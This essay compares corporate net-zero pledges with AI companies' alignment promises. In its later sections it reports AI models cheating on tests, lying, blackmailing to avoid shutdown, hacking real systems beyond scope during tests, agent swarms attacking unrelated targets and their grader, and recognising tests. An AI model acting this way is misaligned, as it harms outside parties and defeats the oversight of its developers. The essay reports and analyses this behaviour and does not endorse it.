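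Lex, a column in the Financial Times, used the tenures of each company's past CEOs to estimate how many people would run it before its net-zero date. The estimate was at least four for most companies and more than ten for the cement maker LafargeHolcim, though LafargeHolcim's current CEO had already served twice as long as his predecessor, who left after two years. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, might still be CEO of Facebook and accountable for its target in 2030, since he had already held the job for longer than the time remaining.

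Griffith University's *Future generation boards no time travel needed* reviewed 166 companies responsible for up to 80% of corporate industrial emissions and found that their CEOs were 59 on average. The average CEO would be 87 at the 2050 deadline, which was then 28 years away.

However, companies have reasons to choose 2050 that are unrelated to their CEOs. Lex found that oil companies, airlines and cement makers had generally chosen that date, while companies with small carbon footprints chose earlier ones. A cement maker's late deadline may therefore reflect how hard it is to make cement without emissions. *Corporate net zero targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026) traces the 2050 date to a 2018 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which found that global net zero by mid-century was broadly consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C. Among 1,972 large companies, mostly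 in high-emitting industries, the number with a net-zero pledge rose from 70 in 2019 to 1,236 in 2024, which is too fast to be explained by CEOs getting closer to retirement.

Most corporate pledges fall due well before 2050. Kacperczyk's *Decarbonization Commitments* found that close to half of those reported to the Carbon Disclosure Project (now CDP) had a deadline less than eight years away, and only 9% had one in 2050 or later. *Behind Schedule*, an earlier analysis by Aldy, Bolton, Kacperczyk and colleagues, found that close to half were due within five years and only 6% in 2050.

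These figures are compatible with the 1,236 net-zero pledges because a company can have several targets. If a company promises cuts by 2027 and 2030 and net zero by 2050, two of its three targets are short-term. The distant targets may get more than their share of attention. *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) found 2,417 announcements in news headlines from 2006 to 2023, of which 26% named 2050 and 31% named 2030.

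The shorter deadlines only partly answer the charge. At the departure rate in the earlier pledge model, about 14% a year, a CEO has a 47% chance of still being in office after five years and a 30% chance after eight. Many of the shorter pledges will therefore also outlast the CEOs who made them. A CEO whose only aim is to avoid the deadline has little reason to choose 2050. Frank, the 63-year-old who expects to retire in two years, could avoid it with a three-year pledge, which would also sound more impressive.

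### What happened to the targets for 2020

Nobody can yet say whether companies will keep their promises for 2050, but many earlier targets have expired. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) checked 1,041 companies that had reported to CDP a target ending in 2020. Each target ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of the company's direct emissions or of the emissions from its purchased energy. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

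| Outcome | Companies | Share | Companies with media coverage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 |

A target "disappeared" if the company kept reporting to CDP but stopped mentioning the target before meeting it or reporting the final result. Finnair had a target for 2020 but didn't mention it in its financial statements when that year arrived, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The airline had instead set new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

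Some companies probably dropped a target because they were going to miss it, while others replaced it with a more ambitious one. Jiang and colleagues could work out the result for disappeared targets that limited total emissions, and 63% of those companies would have missed. If the same rate applied to all 320 companies whose targets disappeared, about 202 would have missed. Adding the 88 acknowledged failures would bring the total to 290 companies, or 28% of the sample instead of 8.5%. The pandemic doesn't explain most of the disappearances, because only 15% happened in 2020.

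The achievement figures are also somewhat inflated. They rely on companies' own reports, and they count a company that met one target and dropped another as having achieved its targets. Companies with 2020 targets had better environmental records than other companies that reported to CDP, so companies now making pledges for 2050 may do worse.

Companies tended not to disclose that they had missed their targets. Twelve companies issued press releases about the outcome of their targets, and all twelve had met them. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that failed. Only 26 of the reports acknowledged the failure, and only 16 used words like "failed" or "missed". Unlike most of the research on CEOs, this is direct evidence about the honesty of claims, though it concerns omissions more than fabrications.

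On average, the failures were not followed by significant changes in the companies' share prices, environmental ratings, tone of press coverage or number of environmental proposals from shareholders. However, companies that missed an unambitious target received lower environmental scores from the rating agency MSCI. The announcements of the targets years earlier had been followed by better press and higher environmental scores. The media covered 89 companies' announcements and 51 companies' results.

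The media covered three of the failures, those of FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, and all three companies had admitted them in their own reports. Between the day before the news article and ten days after it, shares in Kraft Heinz fell by 5.8% and those in FedEx by 4.2%, relative to what the market would predict. These two cases are weak evidence that the coverage caused the falls, since other news could have moved the shares. But if companies are penalized for admitting a failure, a CEO who is still in office at the deadline can easily avoid the penalty by not admitting it.

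In the pledge model, leaving early benefits executives because they escape a penalty. If that penalty is close to zero, an executive who will stay for 30 years can make the same promises as one who will leave next month, so career horizon should make little difference. This would weaken the theory that CEOs overstate because they expect to be gone.

But Jiang and colleagues measured the consequences for companies, not for CEOs. A board could lose patience with a CEO or cut the CEO's bonus without affecting the company's environmental rating. In their study of announcements, they found that companies that tied executives' pay to environmental or social results were more likely to cut emissions after announcing a target. The pay may not have caused the cuts, because such companies may also have boards that care more about the climate.

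The same study suggests that investors expected some companies to spend real money on their pledges, and had some success in predicting which ones. Share prices fell by an average of 0.235% over the five days around an announcement, or about $24 million for a company worth $10 billion. They fell further when the company's environmental disclosures were more credible, for example because an outside firm had checked its emissions figures. Companies whose shares fell further also later made larger cuts in emissions relative to their size.

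In the 2020 results, Jiang and colleagues did not find that more ambitious targets failed more often. This gives little support to the idea that CEOs often failed because overconfidence led them to promise unrealistically large cuts. An overconfident CEO could still have missed a modest target by underestimating how hard it was.

### Moving the deadline

A company can get out of a target before it expires. According to *Evolving Practices of Corporate Carbon Target Management* (Callery and Kim, 2023), roughly half of active carbon targets change before the target year. Some changes make the target look more ambitious while reducing the effort it requires. Callery and Kim call these deceptive target changes in *Set & Done?* (2025) and treat them as a form of decoupling.

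Suppose a company emits 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and promises to cut those emissions by 20% in five years. It then replaces that promise with one to cut them by 30% in ten years.

| | Original target | New target |
|---|---|---|
| Headline cut | 20% | 30% |
| Years allowed | 5 | 10 |
| Further cut needed each year | 4,000 tonnes | 3,000 tonnes |
| Emissions in year 5 | 80,000 tonnes | 85,000 tonnes |
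| Total emissions in years 1 to 5 | 440,000 tonnes | 455,000 tonnes |

The headline cut is now 50% larger, but the company has to cut a quarter less each year. Whether this is worse for the climate depends on what the company would have done after meeting the original target. If it would have stopped at 20%, its emissions over the ten years would be 840,000 tonnes under the original target and 835,000 under the new one. The new target is then no worse in this example, provided the company meets it.

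The companies that made such changes don't seem to have been on course to meet their targets. *Do companies use long-term carbon targets to defer near-term action on emissions?*, the researchers' own summary for the Journal of Management Studies, reports that these companies' emissions rose significantly more in the near term. The study covered 546 companies, according to Fordham Now, a university news site. Fordham Now also reports that in a newer study by the same researchers, emissions grew even at companies that had strengthened their targets, because they tended to give themselves more time. Those companies didn't invest more in cutting carbon either.

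Callery and Kim attribute the changes to pressure on a company rather than to its CEO's plans. A company with a small target faces demands for a bigger one, while a company with a large target worries about missing it. Moving the deadline helps with both problems, and these changes were most common among companies with very small or very large targets. Pressure from long-term shareholders and from climate resolutions at shareholder meetings strengthened the pattern. This suggests investors who care about the distant future may look at the size of a promised cut and overlook the date. Media controversy over a company's emissions made deceptive changes less likely.

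A later deadline also suits a CEO who wants to avoid being judged. If 14% of CEOs leave each year, moving a target from five years away to ten cuts the chance that the CEO will still be in office at the deadline from 47% to 22%. Researchers could check whether companies are more likely to postpone a deadline when doing so moves it past the CEO's expected retirement.

Companies sometimes weaken a pledge while the CEO who made it is still in charge, so a CEO can escape a distant deadline without leaving. In February 2023 BP changed its 2030 target for reducing oil and gas production from a 40% cut to a 25% cut. Bernard Looney, who had announced the original target in 2020, was still CEO. Aldy and colleagues note that BP's share price rose after the announcement, but they think this was probably because BP reported very high profits at the same time.

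### What companies did after pledging net zero

Dietz and Hastreiter tested whether net-zero pledges are only talk. They used difference-in-differences to compare changes in emissions and management practices at companies that pledged with changes at similar companies that hadn't, matched by size, industry, region, emissions and climate management. They did not study the wording of the pledges.

The study found no large or immediate fall in emissions after companies made pledges. Most estimates showed a decrease, especially two to three years after the pledge, but the margins of error were wide. For the roughly 1,600 companies in the main emissions data, the results were compatible with either no effect or a modest cut. A smaller set of about 200 companies had better data, such as emissions per tonne of steel, and showed a larger fall. But that set was too small to match companies that pledged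 with similar ones that didn't, so the two groups may have differed in other ways that affected their emissions.

The evidence on management was also mixed. Dietz and Hastreiter counted how many of 13 climate practices each company followed, and the count didn't rise after a pledge. This was partly because companies without pledges were catching up on basics such as publishing a climate policy. The researchers then gave more weight to rare practices:

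weight = log (companies in the sample / companies that follow the practice)

The weighting formula includes a tiny adjustment to avoid dividing by zero. It counts a practice that 10% of companies follow about 22 times as much as one that 90% follow. Companies that pledged did improve on this weighted score, which mostly reflects demanding practices such as charging their own projects a price for carbon. The improvement often began in the year before the pledge.

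Dietz and Hastreiter conclude that the pledges are "neither purely symbolic nor immediately transformative", but part of a gradual change that some companies had already begun. If so, a pledge might help commit the next CEO to a plan the current one started, and outlasting the CEO would be an advantage. It is equally possible that companies with better climate management are more willing to make pledges and would have kept improving without them.

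Slow progress doesn't prove that a company was insincere. A steelmaker may reasonably wait to replace its furnaces until a cleaner technology becomes cheaper or the government's climate policy becomes clearer. Waiting still harms the climate, because warming depends on total emissions over time, not just on whether the company reaches zero in 2050. The emissions data ended in 2022 or 2023, only a few years after most of the pledges, so the study can't distinguish a company preparing to act from one that never will.

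### Do distant deadlines go with weaker effort?

If companies choose distant deadlines to avoid acting, those with later deadlines should perform worse. Two sets of results suggest the opposite, but both have problems with how they measure time.

Aldy and colleagues compared the emissions of companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, with a straight line from each company's starting point to its target. Of the companies with pledges, 72% were behind schedule over ten years and 56% over the most recent three. Kacperczyk reports that yearly cuts fell about 2 percentage points short of what the pledges required at companies with later target years, and about 9 points short at companies with earlier ones.

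But a later deadline makes it easier to be on schedule. Halving emissions in 10 years requires cutting 5% of the starting level each year, while halving them in 25 years requires only 2%. A company that cuts 2% a year is therefore on schedule for the 25-year target but would fall 3 percentage points further behind a 10-year target each year. The smaller shortfalls on distant pledges reflect the smaller annual cuts required at least as much as how seriously companies take the pledges.

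Dahlmann, Branicki and Brammer (2017), in *Managing Carbon Aspirations*, avoid this problem by looking at the change in emissions itself. They studied 1,335 companies that reported to CDP between 2010 and 2013 and found that having a target made no overall difference to emissions. However, about 95% of the observations had a target, which left few without one for comparison. Among companies with targets, longer time frames went with larger cuts. Each extra year was associated with a yearly change in emissions 0.11 percentage points lower, or about 1.1 points lower for a target ten years longer.

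Dahlmann and colleagues had expected this, because they thought companies with long targets would be planning major changes instead of easy ones. They also acknowledged the opposite possibility, that long-term goals leave responsibility to later executives. Their result favours the first view, but it was significant only at the 10% level. Companies with longer targets also tended to promise larger cuts, and the researchers tested length and size in separate models, so the apparent effect of length may partly be an effect of size.

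A bigger problem is that the study counted a target's length from its base year, the past year against which the company measures its cuts. BMW, for example, promised to cut its production emissions by 30% between 1990 and 2020. In 2013 this would have counted as a 30-year target, although only seven years remained. The average target in the study lasted 7.5 years by this method, and some of that time had already passed. The study therefore offers little evidence about promises that fall due decades later, or about whether the CEO would still be in office when a target fell due.

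### Do departing CEOs choose later deadlines?

Researchers at Griffith University studied 1,810 companies, 39% of which had an emissions target. After controlling for size, profits, industry and other factors, they found that companies were less likely to have a target if their CEO was older or had served longer. Companies whose CEO would be at least 85 by 2050, and so might well be dead, were 3.9 percentage points less likely to have one. If CEOs made pledges because they would escape the consequences, companies with older CEOs should be more likely to have targets.

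In practice, that test only separates CEOs who were about 57 or older in 2022 from younger ones. The raw shares suggest no steady decline with age.

| CEO's age | Companies | Share with an emissions target |
|---|---|---|
| Under 46 | 172 | 29.7% |
| 52 to 54 | 195 | 45.1% |
| 60 to 62 | 172 | 38.4% |
| 66 to 68 | 32 | 21.9% |
| 68 to 75 | 49 | 26.5% |

Companies with the youngest CEOs were also unlikely to have a target, a pattern that resembles the hump Cabreros and colleagues found in European ESG scores. Young CEOs may run smaller or newer companies, which are less likely to set targets whoever is in charge. The regression controls for company size and age, but it assumes that the remaining effect of the CEO's age runs in one direction.

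The result for tenure is weaker. The share of companies with a target stayed close to 40% for CEOs with up to 20 years of service and fell only after that. The researchers also measured service from the day the person became a company officer, so someone who spent 12 years as finance chief and one as CEO would count as having 13 years of tenure.

Some of the significance levels come from one-tailed tests, which are used to test for an effect in only one direction. This halves the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least that strong by chance. This is fair if researchers choose the direction in advance, but the Griffith team chose it after seeing the results of their first regression. Doubling the reported p-values gives roughly 0.08 and 0.10 for tenure, above the usual limit of 0.05, and about 0.04 for age, which is still below it.

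The analysis compares companies at a single point in time, using targets from December 2021 and CEOs from October 2022, so some CEOs had probably inherited a target from a predecessor. It counted targets for any emissions to air, land or water, with any deadline. The results count against the idea that older CEOs are especially inclined to make pledges, but they don't rule out the possibility that departing CEOs who make one choose a deadline that falls after they leave.

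No published study seems to have compared a CEO's remaining years with the deadline of the CEO's own pledge. Yu, Qiu and Qiao linked shorter career horizons to more greenwashing in China, but not to later deadlines. Most of the data for such a test exist, since CDP records each target's deadline and CEOs' ages are usually public.

One way to test whether CEOs fit deadlines to their own plans is to count how many deadlines fall after the expected retirement of the CEO who set them, then shuffle the CEOs at random among companies in the same industry that set targets in the same year, and count again. If 60% of the real deadlines fall after the CEO's retirement and the figure is still about 60% after shuffling, CEOs aren't fitting deadlines to their own plans. If it drops to 50%, deadlines and retirement dates are linked, and the link needs explaining. Shuffling leaves the deadlines themselves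 unchanged, so the popularity of 2030 and 2050 wouldn't distort the comparison.

But hiring could hide a real effect if boards with long-term plans choose young CEOs to carry them out. Researchers could reduce this problem by leaving out targets that a company set soon after appointing its CEO.

A second test could use the targets for 2020 to check whether pledges fare worse when the CEO who made them leaves. Researchers would compare companies where that CEO was still in office in 2020 with those where the CEO had died, fallen ill or retired normally. They should leave out dismissals, because a board may replace a CEO to abandon an expensive plan. If targets failed or disappeared as often under the CEOs who set them as under their successors, keeping CEOs in office until 2050 probably wouldn't make their companies more likely to reach net zero.

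## What AI leaders have said about solving alignment, and what followed

A leader can say that alignment is solved or nearly so, that a team will solve it by a certain date, that it looks solvable, or that it is unsolved. None of the leaders quoted below says it is solved, though the idea had enough support that Transformer published *No, alignment isn't solved*. Anthropic comes closest by claiming that its current models pose a low risk, and outsiders have been able to check that claim to some extent. Claims that set a deadline are harder to judge because none of the deadlines has passed.

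### OpenAI's four-year goal

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), by OpenAI's head of alignment, Jan Leike, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, set the goal of solving "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", or by July 2027. OpenAI also said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the problem over those four years.

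The usual way to align a model relies on people judging its answers, which stops working once people can't understand those answers. The team therefore planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person, then use a lot of computing power to have it align more capable systems. To check this AI, the team would use AI to help people evaluate its work and would search automatically for bad behaviour. The team would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

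OpenAI's evidence was that several ideas had worked in early experiments, that it had better ways to measure progress, and that researchers could study many of the problems in existing models. It called the goal incredibly ambitious and said it was "not guaranteed to succeed". Leike sounded more confident in a 2023 podcast interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, where he said the approach was "pretty likely going to work". One of his reasons was that judging work is often easier than producing it. For example, a mathematician might take a day to check a proof that took a colleague a year. But he also said he didn't know how to align a system vastly smarter than people, and he thought aligning the next generation of models was more manageable. Another podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), has a section on the four-year deadline.

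OpenAI at least said who would judge its success, by requiring that a solution include evidence and arguments that convinced "the machine learning and safety community". But it didn't say how much of that community had to be convinced. If 60% of researchers were, OpenAI could claim success while critics pointed to the other 40%.

The promise of computing power was even vaguer. A source told Fortune (2024) that the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, 20% in each year would give the team 80,000 chip-years in total, while 5% a year would give it 20,000. The promise also covered only what OpenAI had already secured, so if the company later had a million chips, even 20,000 of them would be 2% of the total.

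The ambiguity may not have mattered much, since half a dozen sources told Fortune that the team never received anything close to 20%. It had to rely on OpenAI's ordinary computing budget, which the company reassessed every quarter.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, ten months after the announcement, and OpenAI closed the team the same month. Leike wrote on X that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, replied, "he's right we have a lot more to do".

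The shortage of computing power is better evidence of an overstated promise than the lack of a solution is. Nobody can guarantee a scientific breakthrough, and OpenAI had said so, but it could decide how to use its own chips. Critics of net-zero pledges worry that a pledge will fail because the person who made it has left. Leike described the reverse order, in which he left partly because he thought the company wasn't supporting the work.

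### What OpenAI has promised since

In August 2024 Altman repeated the 20% figure but applied it to "safety efforts across the entire company", whereas the original promise was for superintelligence alignment. A company that used 2% of its computing power for superintelligence alignment and 18% to stop current chatbots from giving dangerous advice would keep the newer promise but could fall well short of the original. However, the newer promise isn't limited to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, so it could provide much more computing power in total. The change resembles a company revising an emissions target before anyone can judge whether it was met.

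In October 2025 Altman announced a goal of building a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, adding that "we may totally fail". The Superalignment plan also depended on an automated researcher, but one that worked on alignment. An AI that speeds up all kinds of AI research could help solve the alignment problem but also make it more urgent.

More recently, OpenAI has acted on safety without promising a solution. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in 2026.

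The two leaders of the Superalignment team continued their work at other companies. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence. He gave no date for it. Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, where he still wants to build an automated alignment researcher. This continues much of the Superalignment plan, but without OpenAI's pledge.

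### Amodei's goal for 2027

In April 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Interpretability means working out what happens inside an AI model, instead of only observing its behaviour. He also said he would bet strongly on a sophisticated and reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years (2030 to 2035).

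Amodei gave a fair amount of evidence. Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million "features" in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. A feature is a pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept, such as music that expresses discontent. The researchers could also trace some of a model's reasoning. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model activated its feature for Texas and then the one for Austin. In another experiment, one team hid a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools.

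He also said the research had far to go. Even a small model might contain a billion concepts, so 30 million would be about 3% of them. Although he was optimistic about the research, he worried that AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, years before the full MRI.

It will be hard to tell whether Anthropic reaches the 2027 goal, because measuring "most model problems" requires knowing how many problems there are. Researchers could plant 20 flaws in a model and count how many the tools find. If the tools find 15, they detect 75% of planted flaws, but flaws that arise naturally in training may be harder to spot. "By 2027" could also mean either the start of the year or the end.

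Progress has been hard to judge from outside. In January 2026 Leike still described a test of models' behaviour as the best available measure of alignment, and he described methods that look inside models as playing a supporting role. Anthropic's risk assessment that August listed four main limitations, including that some kinds of misalignment might be harder to find than the company expected. Both suggest that interpretability couldn't yet reliably detect most problems, though the deadline hasn't passed.

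The table compares the dated goals, including Altman's automated researcher, which is not itself an alignment goal.

| Goal | Announced | Deadline | What happened to those who announced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the core of superintelligence alignment | July 2023 | July 2027 | Both left within a year |
| Reliably detect most problems in models | April 2025 | 2027 | Amodei is still CEO |
| An "MRI for AI" | April 2025 | 2030 to 2035 | Amodei is still CEO |
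| A true automated AI researcher | October 2025 | March 2028 | Altman is still CEO |

All the deadlines were roughly two to ten years away when the leaders announced them. That is much less time than a net-zero pledge for 2050 allows, so Amodei and Altman may well still be in charge when their goals fall due.

### Leike's case that alignment looks solvable

In January, Leike (2026) wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that alignment "increasingly looks solvable" and that he had never been more optimistic about it. He had been getting nervous in early 2025, when several companies' models cheated on tests, lied or were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. He wrote an internal memo about this at Anthropic and now says the memo "didn't age well".

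Leike's main evidence comes from automated auditing. One AI puts the model under test in a difficult situation, for example as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to get it to misbehave. Another AI judges the transcript. By this measure, Anthropic's September 2025 model was much better aligned than its May models, and its November model was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as the November model. Fairly simple training changes also reduced what he calls agentic misalignment, which includes blackmail, to "essentially 0".

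A model might behave well only because it recognizes that it is being tested. To check this, Anthropic removed some training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 particularly good at recognizing tests. The model then recognized them less often and misbehaved less. If it had only been pretending, we would expect it to misbehave more. Leike concludes that awareness of tests had a fairly small effect on Anthropic's results, though he can't say whether the same is true of other companies' models.

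He doesn't claim that any of this solves the problem that OpenAI gave itself four years to solve. He was one of the two people who announced that goal in 2023, and he was writing two and a half years into the four. He writes that aligning current models is "easy mode", because people can still read and understand what they do, and that aligning systems people can't follow remains "an unsolved problem".

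Leike is optimistic because he thinks people only need to build a trustworthy AI that is as good at alignment research as they are, which is easier than aligning more capable AIs themselves. That AI can then work out how to align the more capable ones, and people can check its work because alignment research is their own field. If people could eventually have solved the problem themselves, an equally good AI should be able to as well.

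This argument is weakest where good work is hard to recognize. Leike admits that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, meaning difficult tasks without a clear right answer, and alignment research is one of them. His response is that parts of the research do have good measures. One of these, performance gap recovered, tests whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model:

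performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose a weak model answers 60% of questions correctly. A stronger model would get 90% if trained on the right answers, but it gets 81% when trained on the weak model's answers. It has recovered 21 of the 30 points, or 70% of the gap. An automated researcher could try thousands of ways to raise this figure. But calculating it requires the right answers, which nobody has for questions that only a superintelligence can answer.

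One of the post's readers raised a different objection, that many copies of one AI could all make the same mistake. Scientists catch each other's mistakes partly because they make different ones. If three independent reviewers each miss 10% of errors, 0.1% of errors get past all three, compared with 10% if the reviewers are copies with identical blind spots. The reader added that judgement calls come up throughout research, for example in deciding what to plot, so people couldn't check them separately from the rest of the work.

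Others are optimistic only under certain conditions. According to Transformer, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks people could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7% with political will for international coordination and a lot of investment in safety. This is a forecast of what is achievable, and even a 7% risk is worrying.

### The incidents of 2026

Later events made current models look less well aligned than Leike's scores suggested. In September 2026 Anthropic described four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, happened in January, the month of Leike's post, but Anthropic only found it in August. Anthropic's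 *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

These incidents suggest that a model can do well in the scenarios an auditor thought of and still behave badly in one that nobody planned. They don't contradict the near-zero score for agentic misalignment, because reckless hacking and blackmail are different problems.

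It's hard to say how common such behaviour is. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for a closer look, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. But in most of those runs, the model probably had little opportunity to attack anything real. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran tests with internet access deliberately turned on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of the 43 runs (21%), affecting real people and organizations, although Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off.

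### Warnings

Amodei took these incidents, and a worse one at OpenAI, as a reason to slow down. In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). At OpenAI, a swarm of agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and had tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. His other reason for slowing down was that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

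He also explained why he had changed his mind. When people called for a pause in 2023, he thought models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He now thinks they are good enough to study, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

Other Anthropic staff had warned against complacency before the incidents. In late 2025 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher there, published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a version of a document he had written for colleagues. Despite its title, it describes most current models as "pretty well aligned". Hubinger thought it would be a close call whether to trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus, an older model, or those of a typical person. Like Leike, he did not extend this confidence to much more capable models.

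The heads of rival companies also treated the problem as open in 2025. Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity*, published that June, listed "solve the alignment problem" as the first step in its suggested path forward. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote in November that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer to how to keep a superintelligence safe. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told an interviewer that the chance of catastrophe was not zero and probably not negligible, and Elon Musk of xAI put the chance of annihilation at around 20%. These estimates are opinions, and an outsider would find them about as hard to check as a claim that alignment looks solvable.

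Warnings can benefit a company too. Fortune (2026) described an essay that Amodei published in January as partly a marketing message, because the safety work it promoted also makes Anthropic's models more reliable for businesses, though Fortune did not think he was insincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar point about Amodei's September essay, which called for a slower AI race. Karpf agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous, but he notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public at the time. According to Karpf, Altman and Musk responded favourably to the proposal, although their companies were behind. That counts a little against the idea that it served only Anthropic.

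### Promises and corrections at Anthropic

Amodei's September proposal included one near-term promise that Anthropic could keep by itself, which was to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Two months later, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

In the November essay, Amodei also made a much larger promise, with no date. He wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Outsiders can't easily test the promise, because it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, and they have strong financial reasons to keep believing that they can build AI safely. In the experiments with debaters, people began to favour a side within 15 minutes of learning that they had to argue for it.

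Anthropic had also weakened an earlier, more formal promise to stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner. One is that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, dropped the company's commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei's defence was that the company needed flexibility. He also listed decisions that had cost it money, such as supporting a California AI safety law and blocking dangerous biological requests more aggressively.

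Another complaint, more directly about the honesty of Anthropic's claims, concerns a letter in which the company told Congress that the hacking incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked this back. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they carried on despite signs that the systems were real. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter better and took responsibility for it.

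Outsiders can't easily tell whether the letter deliberately played down the incidents or gave an honest first impression, but Anthropic published the evidence against its own explanation. Few of the companies that missed their 2020 emissions targets were as open about missing them.

### Anthropic's claim that the risk is low

Anthropic regularly publishes an assessment of whether its models might cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Each assessment rates the current risk, so outsiders can question it without waiting for a deadline to pass. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thought some of the report's conclusions might be overconfident but agreed that a significant risk was unlikely (*Review of the Anthropic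 Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

Anthropic then raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The assessment covered models as of July 15. Anthropic thought the evidence could still support "very low" but chose the higher rating, which we would not expect from a company determined to look as safe as possible.

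Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this rating by arguing that the models probably can't do much harm in secret, that known misalignment would cause little harm, and that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely to affect a model's behaviour across the board. It also argues that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the damage if some of this were wrong.

Anthropic bases its claim about unknown misalignment on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way it trained these models, and tests of the finished models. It concludes that such misalignment is very unlikely, though each kind of evidence alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining weak evidence into a strong conclusion is reasonable if the pieces are independent.

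For example, suppose the chance of hidden misalignment starts at 20%, and three reassuring results are each three times as likely if the model is aligned. If the results are independent, the chance falls to about 0.9%. If all three come from methods with the same blind spot, they may provide no more evidence than one result, in which case the chance falls only to about 7.7%. Anthropic lists the possibility that models recognize its tests more often than it believes. A misaligned model that recognized the tests could pass several kinds of them.

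### What METR's reviewers found

METR reviewed the misalignment section in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

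So Anthropic and METR agreed on the rating but disagreed about how well Anthropic had supported it. This matters because a low risk can have different causes, as these invented figures show.

| Model | Chance of severe misalignment | Chance that it would then cause a catastrophe | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well aligned and very capable | 0.1% | 20% | 0.02% |
| Possibly misaligned but limited | 20% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
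| Possibly misaligned and very capable | 20% | 20% | 4% |

The first two models are equally safe today. But if the second one's successor is much more capable and no better aligned, the risk becomes 200 times higher. METR's explanation suggests that the models of July 2026 were more like the second than Anthropic's report implied. Similarly, a steel company's emissions can fall because a recession has closed half its furnaces. Its claim of lower emissions would be accurate, but would be a poor guide to its emissions once the furnaces reopen.

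This was a fairly light check. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review. However, Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions during the publication process.

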